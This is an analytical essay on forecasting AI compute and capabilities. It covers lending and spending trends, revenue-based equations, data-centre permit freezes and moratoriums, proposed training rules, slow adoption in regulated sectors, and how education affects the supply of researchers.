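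Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the part it does not, though the cheaper debt also gets repaid first. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deal shows that investors will lend against revenue a laboratory has yet to earn. It is weaker evidence of how they would lend without a large supplier supporting the borrower.

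By October, borrowing had become much more expensive for weaker companies. 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a Chinese account of an industry conference, reports yields near 15% on the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. A bond for a cluster serving Anthropic also yielded about 15%. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the conference that companies other than the largest cloud providers were taking on nearly half of the construction, and that they struggled to borrow unless a large company had promised to buy their capacity. The Information had already described capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck.

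High interest rates slow the growth of compute less than a refusal to lend. Repaying $10 billion over five years in equal instalments costs about $2.4 billion a year at 5.75% and $3.0 billion at 15%. At the higher rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget could rent about a fifth less hardware. That is a one-off loss of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or a few weeks of progress at recent rates. If lenders stopped altogether, spending could grow only as fast as revenue and existing profits allowed.

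### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project began using revenue in its forecasts in August 2026. Its method relates the leading laboratory's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If $R_0$ is today's revenue, $K_0$ today's score and $R^*$ the revenue a laboratory would have when it reaches the Automated Coder, the score at that milestone is

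$$K^* = K_0 + 15\,\log_{10}\frac{R^*}{R_0}.$$

The forecasters guess $R^*$ and use their model to calculate when AI will reach $K^*$. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion in July. From there, if $R^*$ is $1 trillion (a number chosen only for illustration), the milestone is about 18 index points away. That would take 14 months at the 15 points a year the forecasters assumed in August, or 27 months at 8 points a year. Raising the guess to $3 trillion would add 7 points, or almost six months at the faster rate.

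Working through capability has an advantage over extending the revenue curve directly, because the forecast can then account for a slowdown in building data centres or a speed-up as AI automates research. The forecasters also acknowledge several weaknesses. Laboratories can earn more without any gain in capability by devoting a larger share of their compute to customers or by raising their margins. Even if that share and those margins stayed fixed, revenue might not rise exponentially with the index. Nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to the Automated Coder, and revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than the speed-up programmers get from AI. The forecasters adjust for some of this manually. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expect that to slow soon and use a median of 5- to 7-fold for current annual growth.

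One of the forecasters was struck that the methods based on revenue, coding uplift and time horizon gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods use the same model and the same projected growth in compute and staff. Those projections date from December 2025, and another of the forecasters said in August that his expectations for AI investment had since risen.

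Because revenue still buys no extra chips in the project's model, closing the loop takes one more equation. Let $\beta$ be the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the notation used earlier, revenue grows at $\beta(g_S+g_H+g_M)$ OOMs a year. If a laboratory spends a fixed share of its revenue on training, spending must grow at the same rate, so

$$g_M = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(g_S+g_H).$$

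The next table uses the earlier example, in which software efficiency triples and hardware improves 1.4-fold each year.

| $\beta$ | Revenue gain from tenfold effective compute | Spending growth that revenue can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6× | 1.4× a year |
| 0.3 | 2.0× | 1.8× a year |
| 0.45 | 2.8× | 3.2× a year |
| 0.6 | 4.0× | 8.6× a year |

The 3.2-fold growth in spending that the example assumes therefore pays for itself only if each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies revenue by at least 2.8. The AI Futures Project's 5- to 7-fold yearly revenue growth implies a multiple of roughly 4 to 6 in this example, well above 2.8. At such values, spending under the equation would grow faster than chip factories could expand, which fits a market where customers compete for scarce capacity.

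The past value of $\beta$ is probably too high, however, because some of the revenue growth came from people discovering what existing models could do, which economists call diffusion. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, so the equation attributes some sales to new models that older ones would have made anyway. Once diffusion slows, $\beta$ could fall below 0.45 without any change in the technology. The equation is so sensitive near 0.45 that modest disagreements about future sales lead to large disagreements about future compute.

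### Better algorithms and the chip bill

Epoch AI argued that better algorithms usually raise spending on compute, whereas many commentators expected laboratories to need fewer chips when DeepSeek's efficient models drew attention in early 2025. Epoch gave two reasons. A more efficient method makes a very large training run more rewarding, because the same money buys a better model. It also makes AI cheaper to use, and if AI can replace other things people pay for, including labour, customers will move more of their spending to it.

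The second effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else. Suppose a better algorithm halves the price of a task. Customers will spend 50% more if they then buy three times as many tasks, but 25% less if they buy only 1.5 times as many. Epoch AI prefers using this elasticity to invoking the "Jevons paradox", the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase its total use, because studies of modern energy markets mostly find that efficiency reduces consumption.

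The record so far favours Epoch AI's view. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold, so better algorithms don't always reduce spending on chips. This doesn't show that better algorithms caused the growth, since investors might have spent almost as much for other reasons.

As computers got cheaper, spending on them first rose and then fell as a share of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the cost per calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American output in 2000, but that share fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had become saturated, much as someone with one phone gains little from a second. It thinks AI could escape this if it learns to do most human work. In the United States, wages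 take about 60% of output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute would have room to grow a hundredfold.

Software progress and spending on compute reinforce each other as long as people keep finding new uses for AI. A forecaster who lowers the estimate of software progress should usually lower spending growth too, since models that improve more slowly attract less investment. In a saturated market, software progress would instead reduce spending, because a laboratory that found a better algorithm would order fewer chips.

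### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Since the surge of 2023, growth in sales of computing power has settled at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes that surge, so forecasts that rely on it carry the surge forward. Over four years, the difference between 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of three. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant, and it may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's chips show no such pause, as the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

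OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a time by renting a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world's total only doubles each year, they will reach 80% in two years. After that, for them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

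Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing about 23%. On those trends, Alphabet's spending would overtake its operating cash flow around the first quarter of 2027, and Meta's around the third. But in October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the boom had already pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning that they invest more than their operations bring in. All five companies were still profitable in June, and Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. They can keep spending like this for some time, but how long now depends partly on outside investors.

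The most pessimistic prominent forecast comes from the research firm Gartner. It estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn an acceptable return on the investment they have announced, but it expects at most $3.6 trillion (Cooter 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning at a rate of about $175 billion a year in June 2026, which suggests roughly $150 billion for the whole year. From that starting point, revenue would have to grow about 1.85-fold a year to total $3.6 trillion over 2026 to 2030, and about 2.4-fold a year to total $8.5 trillion.

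The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has more than tripled every year since 2023, so 2.4-fold growth a year is possible. But it would have to last until 2030, when yearly revenue would be around $5 trillion, or several per cent of the world economy. Gartner's forecast implies that growth will slow to less than 2-fold a year quite soon. Such a slowdown would be normal for companies of this size, but an investor who expects AI to take over much of office work has no reason to accept the forecast.

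SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips on 13 November, 11 days after its previous release. It sends its update notes to subscribers of its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, so the details reached the public through press reports. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026); *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter 456X Semi-AI; and TMTPost's Chinese news report *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. The earlier forecasts for 2027 to 2029 are calculated from the reported percentage cuts.

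| Year | Earlier forecast | November forecast | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 774 | 627 | 19% |
| 2028 | 1,053 | 758 | 28% |
| 2029 | 1,349 | 796 | 41% |
| 2030 | 1,531 | 923 | 40% |

The two main reasons, according to SemiAnalysis, were that the laboratories had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter and that debt and equity had become harder to raise. Delays to American data centres mattered less. These are the revenue and finance links of the loop, and they weakened together, as one would expect from the earlier table on revenue growth.

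The cut reduces forecast compute by less than it reduces forecast spending. The newsletter attributes most of the cut to falling prices for memory and for Nvidia's chips, and buyers who pay less per chip still get the computing power. The spending forecast for 2027 to 2030 fell by about a third, but the forecast area of processor silicon for 2026 to 2030, a rough guide to the number of chips, fell by only 17%. The slowdown in spending growth is more important, and it was already in the earlier forecast, which had spending growing only 25% a year from 2027 to 2030. The new forecast has 14%. Either would be a sharp slowdown from the 70% growth in hyperscaler spending.

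The companies that rent out chips report no shortage of customers. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, quotes CoreWeave's chief executive saying in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was renewing contracts at prices 20% higher. CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50% in a single quarter. The prices are better evidence of demand than the executives' statements, because customers pay them and older chips would be getting cheaper in a glut.

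Full data centres are not independent evidence of demand from final customers, though. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of the tight supply, and both rent chips partly with investors' money. If their sales disappointed, their orders would fall and the shortage could end quickly. High prices in 2026 are also weak evidence about the market in 2029, when the capacity companies are now building will be in use.

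Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated growth in AI spending and revenue. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about a third in 2026. Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027, and their combined run rate passed that figure more than a year early. Epoch AI noted that at the start of 2026 both companies expected revenue to grow more slowly than its past trend, but Anthropic's then grew about sevenfold in seven months.

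Wall Street analysts now expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, followed by forecasts of between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion for every year from 2027 to 2030. Analysts have underestimated this spending for three years and may well do so again, and a flat forecast several years out usually means that they have little information about those years. However, their underestimates all come from one boom, and forecasters who raised their estimates every year in the late 1990s were right only until 2000.

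Revenue gives the earliest warning of which way this will go. You and Bye note that the two laboratories' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn against reading much into the exact dates. Even the slower pace is about sevenfold growth a year. SemiAnalysis cites slower growth in new revenue in the third quarter, but that slowdown would have to continue for several more quarters before it threatened spending that the companies have already committed.

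Forecasters have little reason to expect growth in compute to collapse in 2027, since the companies have ordered most of the chips and sold much of the capacity. The plausible paths diverge over the following three years. If spending is flat, as Wall Street expects, and chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year per dollar, the computing power sold each year will be 3.3 times as high in 2030 as in 2027. SemiAnalysis's November forecast gives about 4.9 times, or more if falling prices make chips improve faster per dollar. The 2.5-fold trend gives nearly 16 times. The highest and lowest figures differ by 0.7 OOMs, which is about seven months of progress at the rates in the earlier example if software progress is unaffected, and roughly twice that if it slows along with compute.

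## Regulation, permits and slow adoption

A company can't use the chips it has bought until it has land, electricity and permission to build. Governments can also control what laboratories train and how customers use the resulting models. The five main forecasts either leave regulation out or assume it won't interfere. How much that matters depends on whether a rule affects construction, training or use.

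| Where the rule acts | Examples | Effect on AI's capabilities | Effect on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Building permits, grid connections, limits on chip exports | Slows compute, but only after companies finish the projects they have started | Slows it too, because the same data centres serve customers |
| Development | Safety tests, waiting periods, caps on training | Direct | Delays new models |
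| Use | Professional licences, liability, drug approval | Only through lost revenue | Direct |

### Land, power and permits

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every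 door.

Most of these votes bind a single town, but states can impose wider bans. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It halts new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts (0.05 gigawatts) while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. It can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a ban earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

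Texas matters more than either, because SemiAnalysis expects it to have close to 30% of the capacity that American developers add in 2028. On 21 September its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres. The regulator had resumed approvals by 17 November (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The pause was also incomplete, as two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*).

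Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). She wants it to last until the state passes new laws on data centres. The legislature sits from 12 January to 31 May 2027, so the freeze could last four or five months, or seven to eight if permits had to wait until the new laws took effect in late summer. In 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*.

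Limited electricity supply can delay projects that no politician opposes. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit this growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the agency does not expect developers to build them all. Its projection already accounts for these delays, so forecasters who use it should not subtract them again.

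### How many data centres are late?

Analysts disagree about how much of the planned data-centre capacity is late. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 of the 12 GW due in the United States that year were under construction. Other outlets turned this into the claim that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, disputed both parts of that claim. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells construction data, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They concluded from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also argued that most of the supposedly late projects were announcements without financing, equipment or a grid connection,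 which nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Announcements are an unreliable guide to construction. In April, for example, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that the cloud giants build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that companies rent.

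Sightline and SemiAnalysis are partly measuring different things. Sightline's figure is closer to the share of announcements that are met on time, while SemiAnalysis tries to estimate how much capacity will arrive, which is what a compute forecast needs. The research firm Dell'Oro does see a real constraint. It concluded in July that local opposition was blocking or delaying "a meaningful share of announced projects", as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* reports, though this is also a share of announcements.

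SemiAnalysis has also checked moratoriums project by project, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports its October results. About 21 GW of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums, but the bans were likely to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW. Most bans did not cover the project's site, the permit it needed or the period when it needed one. The count excluded the Texas pause. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in 2027. Even if all 2.3 GW had been due that year, the loss would be 6% of the new capacity, or 0.03 OOMs. That is about nine days of progress at the earlier example's rate of 1.13 OOMs of effective compute a year.

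Individual sites can still face long delays. In June, Oracle told investors that customers would get its planned large campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. The original design had two sets of gas turbines, each expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons but also need gas. New Mexico refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then began a full review of the route.

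The data center capacity due in 2027 looks fairly likely to be finished on time. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count more than 24 GW in advanced construction across just 40 campuses, all due that year. That is close to the total of about 25 GW that a prominent investor had guessed developers would finish.

Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, forecast 62 GW of new capacity in the United States for 2028 and note that developers have not started building most of it. Goldman Sachs has a lower figure of 52 GW and warned that policy changes after the midterms could reduce growth, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Barkin and colleagues worry less about candidates who want only conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades, than about those who want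 a freeze, because developers can meet conditions and carry on, whereas a freeze forces them to wait.

For a rough upper limit on the progress lost to delays in Texas, suppose all the capacity due there in 2028 were delayed, developers built nothing elsewhere to replace it, and the laboratories lost the same share of their compute. New American capacity would fall by 30%, or 0.155 OOMs, which is about seven weeks of progress in the example. Barkin and colleagues estimated before the election that states with a pro-pause candidate for governor held roughly 30 GW of the 2028 pipeline. If that much were delayed, the loss would be about three months.

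These are one-off losses, and the late data centres eventually open. A delay of a year or more would require a lasting slowdown in compute growth. Permanent limits in many states might cause such a slowdown if companies could not build abroad instead.

### Rules on development

Rules on training affect capabilities directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not cap training or impose a waiting period. The stronger proposals of 2026 came largely from the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis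 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

Amodei described the proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

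The wait would cost less than its length, because people and older models would carry on working. Suppose software research goes $v$ times as fast with the new model's help as without it. If the laboratory waits $W$ days, the time lost is

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{v}\right).$$

If the new model speeds up research by 30%, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays software progress by two to three weeks. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 to 45 days. For a laboratory that makes one such leap a year, a delay of two to three weeks would barely change a forecast of several years.

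The wait hardly changes a forecast of gradual progress, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If each generation of models could build the next within a month, a compulsory gap of 60 to 90 days would make each cycle three or four times as long. That could greatly lengthen the last stage of the AI Futures Model, in which AI goes from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them. The AI Futures Project's published dates don't include this delay, because they assume no government slowdown.

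Laboratories can also hold models back voluntarily. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. The companies would lose revenue, but the models could still speed up research. A ban on releasing models therefore limits their use, even though it applies to the developer, while Amodei's wait limits what a laboratory does in private.

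### AI as a normal technology

Rules on use include medical licensing, court rulings on liability for mistakes, and drug approval. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on such institutions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, their first use, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the last stages to take decades where mistakes have serious consequences.

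They give two main reasons for this slowness. One is that products often fail outside the laboratory. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. The other reason is that people learn how to use a technology safely only by using it, and in a dangerous setting they have to learn in small steps, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Better models don't shorten real-world testing or this learning much.

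In *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado similarly argued that laws and politics hold back housing, energy, transport and health more than a lack of technology does. Land-use rules limit housing, and the internet never broke the power of American estate agents, though he had once expected it to. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of problems in how the industry works. He expected AI to transform media, but estimated that media made up perhaps 2% of the world economy. Dourado was predicting productivity, so AI could become extremely capable without proving him wrong.

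Forecasters of economic growth have the same disagreement. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects barely 0.5. The OECD's economists think licensing, liability and habit will slow adoption. Goldman's think investors will fund whatever earns money and that rules will adapt. Unlike electricity, AI could also help with its own adoption, for instance by preparing applications to regulators. This would help most where paperwork causes the delay, but it would not persuade residents to accept a new housing estate or make patients in a trial respond sooner.

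Critics also say that Narayanan and Kapoor overestimate institutions' power over individuals. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project pointed out that doctors had begun consulting chatbots without waiting for hospitals to approve them. They also expected AI that matched the best human experts to get around obstacles that had slowed earlier technologies. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides later agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if it reached that point soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about capability, which evidence of slow institutional adoption cannot settle.

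The evidence from 2026 supports each side in different parts of the economy. AI Frontiers cites US Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had implemented AI. Yet the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August, which is possible because a small number of firms can spend a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would predict fast adoption in programming, which needs no licence and allows code to be tested before anyone relies on it. Their prediction about regulated work will take several more years to test. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption speeds up beyond technology and finance, in sectors such as health care.

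### When slow use slows capability

Slow adoption affects a capability forecast by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Closing one sector to AI has little effect at first. Health care is roughly a tenth of the economy in rich countries, and losing a tenth of revenue causes a delay of only about two weeks in the earlier example.

Sectors closed to AI matter more as the open ones approach saturation. Suppose rules kept AI out of 40% of the work it could do profitably. The ceiling on AI laboratories' revenue would fall by 0.22 OOMs, and with revenue tripling every year, they would reach it about half a year sooner. Until then, the closed sectors might have little effect on them. The economist William Baumol showed that industries that are hard to automate tend to take a growing share of spending, because everything else gets cheaper. If these are also the regulated industries, the closed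 share of the market will grow as AI improves.

A gradual slowdown in every sector could have a larger effect. If better models can do legal and medical work but customers cannot yet buy it, $\beta$, the response of revenue to effective compute, falls. A drop from 0.45 to 0.3 would delay the milestone by about a year, even if software progress continued unchanged. Investors could cover the missing revenue for a while, as they have for most of the boom. Slow adoption should therefore affect capabilities late, probably after 2028, and only if revenue from programming and other lightly regulated work stops growing fast enough to make up for it.

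### Rules that prompt invention

Regulation can also cause invention, for the same reason that high wages do. If a rule makes pollution expensive, ways to avoid pollution become more valuable. The business economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict but well-designed environmental rules could make firms more innovative, and even more competitive. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. In its weak version, rules lead firms to invent more ways to comply. In its strong version, the inventions earn firms more than compliance costs them.

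Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre tested the weak version in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), using the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005. The scheme requires firms to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted by plants above a certain size, so it can cover one firm and exclude a similar firm with slightly smaller plants. They matched covered firms with similar firms outside the scheme and compared their patents before and after it began.

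Low-carbon patents rose by as much as 10% in the regulated firms, and their other patents did not fall, so the new inventions do not seem to have displaced existing research. But these firms produced only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so Europe's total rose by just under 1%. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis but does not settle the strong version.

By analogy, compulsory safety tests should lead to better methods for testing and monitoring AI, and limits on electricity should lead to more efficient chips and cooling. These effects are worth adding to a forecast of what kind of AI companies build, but they are too small to cancel a delay in a forecast of when it arrives. The New Mexico campus also illustrates how little inventiveness helps if another rule still blocks a project. Ready-made fuel cells solved Oracle's pollution problem, but the site still had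 no gas pipeline.

### Stating a legal delay in numbers

"Regulation might slow AI" is too vague to put into a forecast. A usable statement gives the probability $p$ that a legal delay begins in any one year, its length $L$, and the share $h$ of normal progress that it stops while it lasts. If the delay can happen only once and the milestone is $t$ years away, the average delay is approximately

$$D = hL\left[1-(1-p)^t\right].$$

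The part in brackets is the chance that the delay begins before the milestone. The formula slightly overstates $D$, because a pause that starts just before the milestone cannot have its full effect. The next table applies the formula to a milestone 3.5 years away, using guessed inputs to illustrate the method.

| Legal delay | Yearly probability | Length | Share of progress stopped | Chance within 3.5 years | Time lost if it happens | Average delay |
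|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit freeze in a large state | 40% | 9 months | 15% | 83% | 1.4 months | 1.1 months |
| National halt to new data centres | 10% | 12 months | 30% | 31% | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Ban on larger training runs | 5% | 24 months | 70% | 16% | 17 months | 2.8 months |

The state freeze and the national halt have the same average delay but affect a forecast differently. The freeze will probably happen, so it moves the most likely date back by about six weeks. The halt probably won't happen, so it leaves the most likely date unchanged and shifts some probability to later dates. The training ban has a stronger effect of the same kind. It changes the forecast to an 84% chance of 3.5 years and a 16% chance of nearly five, and adding the 2.8-month average delay to the date would match neither outcome.

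Proposed laws are weak evidence for a high $p$. By July 2026, 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centres, but only New York had a statewide moratorium, and that came from the governor. An explicit promise from an incoming governor, as in Texas, justifies a much higher $p$. Announced lengths are a poor guide to $L$, since politicians can end a pause early or extend it. The 35 permitting actions in Texas are a reason to keep $h$ well below one, even for a freeze that sounds total.

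The yearly probability of a restriction can also change. A serious accident involving AI would raise it in many countries at once, so a forecaster should not treat national, state and foreign restrictions as independent events. Some rules never expire, as the nuclear industry found. The forecaster cannot enter a length for these and should lower the growth rate of compute or software instead. An American ban on large training runs would have its full effect on when American laboratories reach a milestone, but it would delay the first laboratory anywhere only until a foreign competitor caught up with where the Americans would have been.

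## Education and the supply of researchers

A change in education can take decades to have its full effect because it changes who becomes a researcher, whereas a permit freeze slows construction within months. Education matters to AI forecasts because universities train researchers, who are part of the research input in forecasting models. Schools and universities also train the much larger number of people who put inventions to use, and those people influence how quickly AI spreads and earns money.

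### More researchers for the same progress

The number of components on a computer chip of a given size has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort was rising in other industries, products and firms while each researcher achieved less. If the 18-fold rise took about 45 years, the number of chip researchers had to grow by 6 or 7% a year to keep progress steady.

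The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on an earlier draft objected to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 30 million times as much density as the first, and it is hardly surprising that this takes more people. The objection is fair as a point about language, but it does not solve the problem for forecasters who extrapolate doublings, because each doubling still needs more researchers than the last.

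The two figures give a rough estimate of the returns to research. The number of researchers doubled just over four times while density doubled about 25 times, so density doubled about six times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson's figure for hardware, which is based on spending, was similar at about five.

Davidson estimated the returns to software research at only 1.25. At that value, tripling software efficiency every year would require research input to grow about 2.4-fold a year, far faster than any country can expand its universities. Either the returns are higher than Davidson estimated, or laboratories have found the extra input by buying more compute for experiments and hiring people away from other employers.

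### Do more graduates mean more inventions?

Inventors are unusually well educated, but inventive people may be more likely to study. Two studies avoid this problem by using government policy changes that gave more people access to science and engineering degrees.

Finland began teaching engineering at three more universities, in Oulu (1959), Tampere (1965) and Lappeenranta (1969). Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, matched the American patents of Finnish inventors from 1988 to 1996 to records of the Finnish workforce. They measured the distance by road from each person's birthplace to the nearest technical university in the year that person turned 18. They assume this distance affects whether someone invents anything only by affecting whether that person studies engineering. Being 100 km closer raised the chance of getting an engineering degree by about a tenth.

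People who became engineers because a university was nearby each produced roughly 0.3 extra patents over the nine years, about 2.5 times the effect that a simple comparison of engineers with other people suggests. Toivanen and Väänänen infer that inventive people had not been the most likely to study engineering, and that the new universities attracted some of them. They calculate that Finns would have obtained 13 to 20% fewer American patents without these universities.

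The estimate is imprecise. With a control for fathers' education, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.6 patents. The areas around the universities may also have had industries that patent more. And the calculation leaves out what the extra engineers would otherwise have done.

Italy's experience was less encouraging. Until 1961, only graduates of academic high schools could take university degrees in science and engineering. A reform then admitted students from industrial high schools, which trained technicians for factories. *Scientific Education and Innovation* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2017) followed 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, of whom 869 later patented something. The study compared industrial students with academic students, whose access to these degrees had not changed.

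Before the reform, 7.4% of industrial students who scored in the top quarter of the final exam obtained a patent. For those who finished school from 1965 onwards, when the university places open to them were no longer limited, the chance was 43 to 54% lower. Among the other industrial students, the chance of a patent rose by 1.2 percentage points for those who finished between 1965 and 1968 and did not change significantly for the rest.

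Nicola Bianchi's explanation in Kellogg Insight's *STEM Degrees Are Good for Careers* (2017) is that the best technicians had worked in factories, close to the machines, and had patented improvements to them. A degree let them move into work that produces few patents, such as self-employed engineering. Weaker students mostly stayed in manufacturing, where a degree brought them better jobs and a larger role in developing new products. Bianchi cautions that Italy then was very different from the United States now, where people without a degree produce few inventions. Evidence from American patents also suggests that the inventions lost in Milan were not especially valuable.

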